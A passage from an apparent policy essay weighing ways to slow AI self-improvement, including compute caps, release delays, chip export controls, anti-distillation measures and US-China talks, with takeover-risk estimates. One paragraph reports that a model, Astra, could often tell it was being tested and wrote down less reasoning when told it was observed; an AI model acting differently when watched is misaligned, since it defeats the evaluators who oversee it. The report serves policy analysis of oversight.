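The rules also differ in when they slow progress most. Fixed compute shares provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with alignment. A minimum age for models, like a waiting period, slows progress most when AI is improving quickly. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid can accept this rule more easily, since they would expect it to be a small burden.

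Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk limit would be the best option, because it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slower. In their example, racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. This is consistent with three companies each running a 1% risk per month for a year and a half, which gives a combined risk of about 42%. Lifland and colleagues call this limit enormously high, and contrast it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that American aviation rules allow. A risk limit also depends on the assessors' judgement, which makes it easier for companies to influence and for a hostile government to abuse.

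Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and caps on how much progress it may make at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Sacks has similarly argued for building products instead of pursuing self-improvement. But Leicht thinks companies could game these limits fairly easily. He also fears that alarmed politicians might turn to flawed mechanisms, such as shutting down a lab or two.

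*how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on the compute a company uses for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap. The tax would give companies a reason to use less compute before they reached the cap. The post rejects taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses as unattractive on their own.

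A fixed cap on research compute is stricter in the long run than a cap on the share of compute used for research. A company limited to 5% can still double its research compute by doubling its total compute.

### What a cut in compute would cost

IFP's estimate implies that each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If the United States halved the compute it used to improve AI, its advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold, and its expected lead, before any copying, would fall from 13 months to 9.75. A second halving would reduce the lead to 6.5 months. This is why ChinaTalk argues that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect.

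The same calculation applies to Chinese losses. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access to chips provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. Losing all of that access would add about 1.3 months to the American lead, offsetting less than half of one American halving.

The compute shares that Lifland and colleagues suggest would reduce research compute much more. If a company now uses half its compute to improve its models, a 5% limit is a tenfold cut and would set the company back 10.8 months. But Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research would also produce capability gains worth another 5% of the company's compute, which makes the cut effectively fivefold. That would still set the company back about 7.5 months, more than the measured lead.

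Whether America would then fall behind depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese labs would be *D* months behind if they learned nothing from American ones, and that copying closes a share *c* of the gap. The measured lead is then

(1 − *c*)*D*.

With *D* = 13 and *c* = ½, this gives a lead of 6.5 months, in line with IFP's estimates. Halving American compute lowers *D* to 9.75 and the lead to 4.9 months, a loss of 1.6 months instead of 3.25. The fivefold cut leaves a lead of 2.7 months, and the tenfold cut leaves just over one month.

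If American development stopped entirely, *D* would shrink by a month every month. Chinese labs would start 6.5 months behind but take 13 months to catch up, because their progress would slow as they had less left to learn from the American models. Lifland and colleagues similarly estimate that the present lead is four to eight months but that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. On these figures, democracies could slow down by more than the length of their lead, which Amodei says is the limit.

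The calculation may be too optimistic about the first few months. Chinese labs would still have plenty of stronger models to copy, so copying might at first still gain them the full 6.5 months. Halving American compute would then shorten the lead by the full 3.25 months, leaving 3.25 months. The benefit of copying would have to shrink eventually, since a copy is usually worse than the original.

### When the halving rule fails

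The loss of 3.25 months assumes a single cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A permanent cap on the amount of compute would keep adding to the loss. IFP's estimate implies that more compute and better methods together multiply a lab's effective compute about 13-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better methods contribute a factor of about 3.5. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, progress would continue at

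log 3.5 / log 13 ≈ 0.49

of its former pace. The United States would lose about six months of progress for every year the cap lasted.

The true loss could be larger, because researchers find better methods through experiments, which also need compute. In the same paper's theoretical model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper tests the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, models trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, and the relationship between compute and task length was about the same. This supports the part of the theory about training compute, but comparing finished models cannot show how much a compute shortage would slow the discovery of new methods.

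Automation makes research depend more on compute. In the earlier simple model of research, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute for experiments. If people do all the work, halving a company's compute reduces discoveries to 71% of their former rate. If AI does all the work, the cut also halves the number of AI researchers the company can run, and discoveries fall to 50%. A compute cap would therefore slow self-improvement more as automation advanced, but it would also shrink the lead more if China had automated its research and had no cap.

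The rule also understates the danger if Chinese labs can innovate without American help. If copying closes only a quarter of the gap, a measured lead of 6.5 months means Chinese labs would be 8.7 months behind on their own. If American labs halted, Chinese labs would catch up in less than nine months instead of 13.

Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies race to superhuman AI before they can protect it, China may steal it almost immediately. If the companies slow down and improve their security first, the American lead could be longer when it matters most.

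### Ordinary safety rules

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander made a similar calculation for much milder rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that already did such tests, METR ($5 million a year) and Apollo Research ($15 million). Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps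 another 1% for the next round of demands (outside safety audits and checks on the location of chips).

He estimated that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. Extra costs of 2% would reduce that ratio to about 9.8. On a logarithmic scale, this shrinks the advantage by less than 1%, so the rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days.

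Alexander considers the objection that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply training costs by about 2.6 and use up five to ten months of the lead. He grants that this could decide a close race, but he thinks chip sales to China matter far more, since one proposal to allow them would have cut the American advantage to about twofold. Safety rules might also help the United States. SB 53, for example, makes companies report how they protect their model weights, and better protection helps keep out Chinese spies.

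Alexander's argument covers the monitoring that a speed limit needs, such as outside auditors and records of which models did which research, but it does not show that the limit itself would have little effect on the American lead. Safety tests cost about the same however fast a company progresses, whereas a speed limit works by slowing the company down. He concedes that future rules could be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and that China would then be a relevant concern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026, praises a plan for a much larger slowdown, but that plan relies on joint regulation with China.

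### Holding back finished models

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk supposes that copying American models saves China about six months. If American companies hold their models for six more months, Chinese labs must also wait six more months to copy them, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

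The effect is easier to see if finished and released models are counted separately. Let *h* be the extra months that American companies hold their models. Chinese labs can now copy only models that are *h* months older, so copying closes a share *c* of a gap of *D* − *h* months. The lead in finished models becomes

(1 − *c*)*D* + *ch*,

and the lead in released models becomes

(1 − *c*)(*D* − *h*).

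With *D* = 13 and *c* = ½ at the start, the two policies have these effects:

| Policy | Lead in finished models | Lead in released models |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halve American compute | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Hold releases for six more months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Halve compute and hold releases for 3.25 more months | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

A six-month delay adds three months to the lead inside the companies but takes three months off the publicly visible lead. Newspapers might report that China was catching up while the real gap was growing. ChinaTalk's simpler version, in which the visible lead hardly changes, would require Chinese labs to lose a full month of progress for every month of delay. That is unlikely, because they also have their own compute and researchers.

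The last row supports ChinaTalk's suggestion that the two policies could be combined. A release delay could make up for a compute cut if American companies kept improving their models during the delay and Chinese labs could copy only what had been released. Spies and departing employees could still take ideas and weights out of a company before release.

Recent defences against distillation weaken the case for delaying releases. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If copying closed only a tenth of the gap, the lead would be much longer, but holding releases for six more months would add less than three weeks to it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures, and ChinaTalk notes that they work less well for coding. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but developers still see the model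 edit files and run tests on their own machines. Chinese labs can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. A release delay would therefore protect the lead most in coding, the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

Longer tests help only if they reveal how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* says that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Six more months of the same tests would not solve either problem, though researchers could use the time to develop better tests.

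### Public access and internal use

A release delay and a limit on internal research harm different people. The delay keeps better models from customers, scientists and the people who defend computer networks, but it does not slow self-improvement inside the company. A limit on internal research lets the public keep using existing models. 80,000 Hours notes that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. They would lose the benefits of future models, or receive them later.

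AI companies already use their best models before the public can. Fist and Khan of IFP warn that if progress sped up, the same head start could put a company much further ahead of the public. The company could use that advantage for cyber operations, for persuasion, or to become very rich. They admit this is speculative but cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of what a very powerful company can do. A mandatory release delay would increase this danger unless the government and outside evaluators could see the unreleased models.

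IFP wants any early measures to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. A cap on research compute can even help existing AI spread, because a company can use the spare chips to serve more customers. A release delay slows the spread of each new model but doesn't affect older ones.

The nine-month age rule would reverse the usual order by letting the public use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build another. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage because society would have time to respond. But as with a waiting period, Chinese labs could use a released model in their research before its developer could. Of these limits, the age rule would therefore give China the most to learn from, though it would also best protect the public from a company's secret advantage.

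Companies would also lose money while they held models back. If only one company did this, its customers, investors and researchers could move to an American rival. A rule for all American companies would remove most of that problem, and ChinaTalk does not expect the lost revenue to go automatically to Chinese labs. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and customers could keep using older American models in the meantime. But American companies need revenue to buy chips. If a release delay led them to use a tenth less compute to improve their models, they would lose about two weeks of progress by IFP's conversion.

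## Export controls, model security and allied cooperation

Delaying a model's release slows Chinese developers only by leaving them older models to copy. Export controls and tighter security can also slow them directly. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that stricter controls would preserve the American lead, giving companies room to develop their models more carefully. He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets, and act against distillation.

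Suppose an American speed limit reduces the American pace to a fraction *s* of what it was, and controls reduce the Chinese pace to a fraction *r*. If *r* is larger than *s*, a lead of *L* months lasts for

*L* / (*r* − *s*)

months. In that time the United States delays its own progress by

*L*(1 − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

months. With a seven-month lead and the American pace cut in half, this gives:

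| Chinese pace | Months until the lead is gone | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 7 months |
| Slowed by a tenth | 17.5 | 8.75 months |
| Slowed by a quarter | 28 | 14 months |
| Halved | The lead lasts | No limit |

If controls slowed China by a quarter, the slowdown would add 14 months instead of seven, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

Most controls, however, cut a rival's compute once rather than slowing the rival by a steady fraction. By IFP's conversion, in which each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, a 9% cut in Chinese compute would offset one 90-day waiting period if the new model raised research speed from 1.7 to 2.0 times the unaided pace. If the new model raised it from 2 to 10 times, offsetting the wait would take a 40% cut. Every new model brings another wait, which would require a further cut. To offset a lasting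 speed limit, controls would therefore have to hold down the growth of Chinese compute year after year.

### How chip sales to China stand

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The administration would receive 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. The administration never offered to allow sales of the next generation, Blackwell, and Trump has repeatedly supported withholding it. Nvidia still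 earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

Chips also reach China illegally. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some had, but said Nvidia had obeyed the law. The Commerce Department had just added Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

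Chinese developers can also rent chips that never enter China. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Covering existing chips closes an obvious gap, but the operator has to know who is behind a customer, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. In January, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote use itself. The bill then sat in the Senate without a hearing, according to *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”* (2026).

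All these arrangements depend on the administration, which could approve the H200 again or relax the rule on data centres. This is the main reason supporters of controls want them written into statute.

### Three bills in the defence package

Amodei asks Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills. By early December all three were close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings doubts that Trump would veto it, because Trump wants the defence spending and the money for the war in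 Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied against a similar measure in the same annual bill. The company has since lost much of its influence because of the Megaspeed affair. The industry is also divided. In September, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a major trade association, over chips (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

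The AI OVERWATCH Act originally required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip sales, and Congress could have blocked a licence by joint resolution. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, this would have done little to stop a president who wanted the sale. The version in the defence package is much stricter. According to Eastland, it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, though Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent. If 18 months is right and the ban starts at the end of 2026, it could lapse in mid-2028. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of that year, so Congress might have to renew the ban when the lead matters most.

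The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as location tracking or inventory checks. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year and lets it choose the method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that one permitted method is a "periodic" audit. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time. This is a fair criticism of audits, and the department could avoid the problem by choosing tracking instead.

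On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. This weakens the objection, which Nvidia and other companies had raised, that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. But tracking chips with an operator's cooperation is easier than finding chips the operator wants to hide.

### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

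A ban on selling chips achieves less if China can make its own. The MATCH Act therefore covers chipmaking machines, many of which come from the Dutch company ASML and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the spring version of the bill would ban the export to China of immersion lithography systems, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, relies on these systems for its 7-nanometre chips, and China has no equivalent for volume production. The bill would also name SMIC, Huawei and three other companies, along with all their subsidiaries, and officials would normally refuse licences to supply them.

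Naming whole companies addresses a weakness in the present rules, which focus on individual factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that a company can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to a more advanced one.

Allied companies also maintain the machines China already has. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Stopping this allied servicing could do more in the short run than any export ban, because it could reduce what existing factories produce rather than only prevent new ones. The version of the bill that negotiators approved in December no longer bans such servicing. It only requires companies to get American permission first, so its effect would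 depend on how often the administration grants it.

The MATCH Act would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. They would then have 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent controls. If those governments did not, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign products that contain American technology. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the deadline would fall around the middle of 2027.

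These controls would cost the Netherlands much more current business than they would cost the United States, even though the lead they protect belongs to American companies. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, while the Dutch company ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue there this year. Washington can probably compel its allies to comply, since their chipmaking machines depend on American parts. But coercion might reduce the goodwill Washington would need from the same governments to agree on a common limit on AI research.

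### Copied models

Controls on hardware don't prevent distillation. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February, mostly on coding by agents. Besides Alibaba, the September report named Xiaomi, which had collected customers' coding sessions. The September total of more than 180 million messages suggests a steep rise, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation.

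Besides hiding their models' full reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI now run programs that flag suspicious requests, and they check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and neither figure measures how much a Chinese model still learns. If the 180 million messages in the September report fell by 90%, 18 million would remain, more than in the February report. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment.

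Copying has continued, partly through resellers outside the companies' control who offer Chinese customers indirect access. Some of them also sell the resulting exchanges as training data. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn from a plausible reconstruction of another model's reasoning, without access to the original. ChinaTalk doubts that technical defences will be enough unless companies restrict access to their models much more drastically, which would also affect honest customers.

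The government could also impose penalties. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and for the administration to put Chinese labs that distill American models on the Entity List. She argues that this would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Being listed would not stop a company that already uses false accounts, but it could end that company's legal access to American chips. The threat is strongest against companies that still have this access, so tightening chip controls weakens it.

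Chinese labs that copy American models through distillation slow down when America does. The essay *America First* discusses this dependence in considering whether the United States could pace AI development alone. Effective defences against distillation would end the dependence, so an American slowdown would no longer automatically slow those labs.

Suppose again that Chinese labs would be 13 months behind without copying. Defences against distillation that cut the share of this gap that copying closes from a half to a quarter would raise the lead from 6.5 months to 9.75. But if American development then stopped, Chinese labs would catch up after 13 months with or without the defences. Chip controls lengthen the 13 months, so they give more time for a slowdown, while the defences mainly increase the lead at the start. The defences would also give more time if copying kept most of its value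 until Chinese labs had almost caught up.

### Stolen weights and research secrets

A waiting period would make a new model's weights more valuable to a thief, because a foreign lab with a stolen copy could use it for research that the developer was not yet allowed to do with it. The lab would have less compute, but it could do AI research with a better model than its American rivals were allowed to use. A speed limit therefore needs better security from the day it takes effect. Anthropic said it delayed pretraining partly to protect the next model's weights, which is consistent with this.

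*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the defence department, intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Companies would struggle to set such a standard alone because they know less than the agencies about how foreign spies work. Each company also has a commercial reason to do no more than match its competitors' security.

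Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill an enormous file, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network. A new training method may be simple enough to explain in one conversation, and employees who change jobs take that knowledge with them. Embedded evaluators would also learn such methods, so they would need vetting and security at least as strict as those for employees.

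### A common limit among democracies

The second step in Amodei's September plan is to set common limits for companies in democratic countries. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly promised to delay their next models, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to hold back better products, whatever the companies' motives.

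Congress could keep antitrust law from blocking a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement in two ways. It could impose the limit itself, so that companies would not need to agree on one with their rivals, or it could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. OpenAI needs an exemption more than Anthropic does, because it wants companies to agree on thresholds among themselves. Senators sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Exclusive: Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A broad exemption might also protect agreements on prices or on keeping out new competitors. An American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe, so companies that sell there would need similar assurances from them.

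A limit in one country also gives companies a reason to do their research in another. This risk is smaller today than it may become, because *America First* calls the United States the only country that can produce a frontier model, and a company that wanted to leave would have to move its computing as well as its staff. But American companies already rent and build data centres abroad, and they could run the restricted experiments there if the law covered only research on American soil. Congress could prevent this by applying the limit to the company wherever it works. Congress would still have no direct authority over a foreign start-up that hired the company's researchers.

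Chips give Washington some influence over such a start-up. *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises Amodei's June proposal for a democratic coalition to coordinate chip access, export controls and safety standards. Members could require anyone seeking access to large numbers of advanced chips to accept the same speed limit. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would show where the chips were, but not what they were being used for.

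Allies may hesitate to depend so heavily on Washington. In June, action by the American government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A government whose hospitals or armed forces relied on those models would have good reason to want a domestic alternative. The emergency powers in the draft SAFE AI Act could make allies want alternatives more, unless they had some say in how those powers were used. A common limit would also have to cover each new frontier developer in an allied country.

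### Whether the controls defeat their purpose

Huang's main argument against chip controls is that excluding Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected home market, in which it can expand, improve its chips and set standards for other countries. Anthropic, which campaigns for controls, has cited an analysis that puts Huawei's computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, The Decoder reports. Huawei could still be growing, because its share would halve if its capacity doubled while Nvidia's quadrupled. But if the forecast is even roughly right, Huawei can't replace the missing American chips in the years for which Amodei proposes a speed limit.

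The objection is stronger over a longer period. A protected market gives Huawei customers and money, but Huawei can use these to get better chips only if its suppliers can obtain the machines to make them. Banning chip sales while leaving the supply of machines open would therefore be the worst combination. Congress has put restrictions on both in one package, but it softened the rule on servicing, which weakens the reply to Huang. The strength of the objection also depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Accepting a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a larger lead now makes much more sense to someone who expects full recursive self-improvement by 2028 than to someone who expects slow progress.

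The Business Times mentions two further objections. Smuggling cases show that people evade the controls, but not that tighter controls would work, and revenue from legal sales pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. Supporters reply that the gap is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect. The formula at the start of this section supports this, since slowing China by only a tenth would extend the time available by a quarter. Enforcement is still a weakness, because both parties think the responsible agency has too few experts and the president may implement the new laws reluctantly. The revenue objection is weak for Nvidia, which already plans without sales to China, but stronger for ASML.

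Controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called American talk of Chinese spies a pretext for a "technological blockade". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Some cooperation is possible with controls in force, since the two governments arranged an incident hotline under them in September. But China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, and it would give up a great deal by limiting its AI research.

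China would probably want something in return for limiting the speed of AI self-improvement, and access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer. Under the MATCH Act, a president could not lift the existing controls on chipmaking equipment without Congress. Supporters see this as an advantage, because Trump or a successor could not trade the controls away for a commercial deal. But a president negotiating a joint speed limit also could not promise to relax them without Congress's approval. Congress could prevent a commercial trade and still leave room for this bargain by allowing the president to suspend particular controls only if China accepted a verified limit on self-improvement.

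## Whether China would accept a limit, and how each side could check

A US president could trade export controls for a joint limit on the speed of AI self-improvement only if China wanted the limit and each government could detect cheating by the other. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, both sides said they would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November.

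The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. This difference is harmless, but a limit would require both governments to agree on terms that are much harder to define, such as "frontier model" and "AI research". Scholars have begun this work unofficially. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS) has held a series of talks with American counterparts, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology.

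Right after the September summit, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' AI efforts, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reprints the report). His unwillingness to open up is a bigger obstacle to a joint speed limit than his dislike of regulation, because neither side could check the other without some access to its AI work.

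In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares these remarks with China's official record of the meeting and finds little more detail in the record. The Chinese account promises greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It doesn't mention chips, and the White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

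The two versions are compatible only because both are vague. "Guardrails" could mean a promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons or a cap on automated research. Neither government announced a limit on training, a definition of the guardrails or any inspections. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is less able to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

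### Chinese warnings about AI

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article does not call for slower development.

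It goes well beyond what the journal's website carried in June, when an essay by Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding of the technology. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the site published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong wanted leading companies to develop AI prudently and build in guardrails, but insisted that refusing to develop it was not the answer. He also blamed the attack partly on America's preference for markets over safety. Different people wrote these pieces, so they are weak evidence that the leadership has changed its mind, but they show that Party outlets now permit talk of AI escaping control.

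Chinese scientists have discussed extinction openly for longer. The Chinese news site Guancha reports that Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that AI had always carried a risk of replacing people and causing their extinction, and that people must never forget their duty to control it.

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both the list and Beijing's refusal to slow down. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A speed limit would do little to reduce that danger, since existing models can already produce convincing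 propaganda.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a research institute linked to China's intelligence services, wrote on 26 November that technology was advancing faster than institutions. American supporters of pacing say the same, but Fu calls for faster lawmaking and a national network that uses AI to detect threats, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He also accused unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain rivals. An American proposal for a joint limit would have to overcome that suspicion, particularly if it came with new chip controls.

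Some observers expect Beijing to restrain its own companies anyway. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it a misunderstanding to assume that China would keep racing if America slowed down. A November opinion article in the New York Times predicted that China would become alarmed and clamp down. The state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed this as fiction and contrasted China's steady progress with the American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development" (*The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*). That denial reflects what Beijing wants to say now, but Beijing might act differently after a serious accident at a Chinese company. Neither prediction is certain enough for Washington to rely on.

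### Chinese work on self-improvement

Chinese developers say they want AI that improves itself, which a speed limit would restrain. Zhipu (the company behind the GLM models, now called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. In March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). This differs from an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, in which Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI described developers as caring more about useful applications than about self-improvement.

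jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI as capable as people but give little thought to AI far beyond that. If so, they would see self-improvement mainly as a cheaper way to do research, and a limit as a pure cost.

In September 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels:

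| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers by level, with about three-quarters at the first two levels and 5.9% at the fifth. They say nobody has solved how to sustain gains over successive generations of models. They expect coding to be the clearest route, because tests give immediate feedback on software, whereas experiments in robotics or medicine are slow and expensive.

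The levels measure how much of the process AI controls, not how fast it goes. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations and veto a release. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in 2025 also measures speed. One sign of its critical level is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024. A ban on Level 5 could allow a very fast Level 2 system, and a speed limit would allow a slow Level 5 system. Negotiators would have to decide which of these they want to prevent.

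### Which limit a follower would choose

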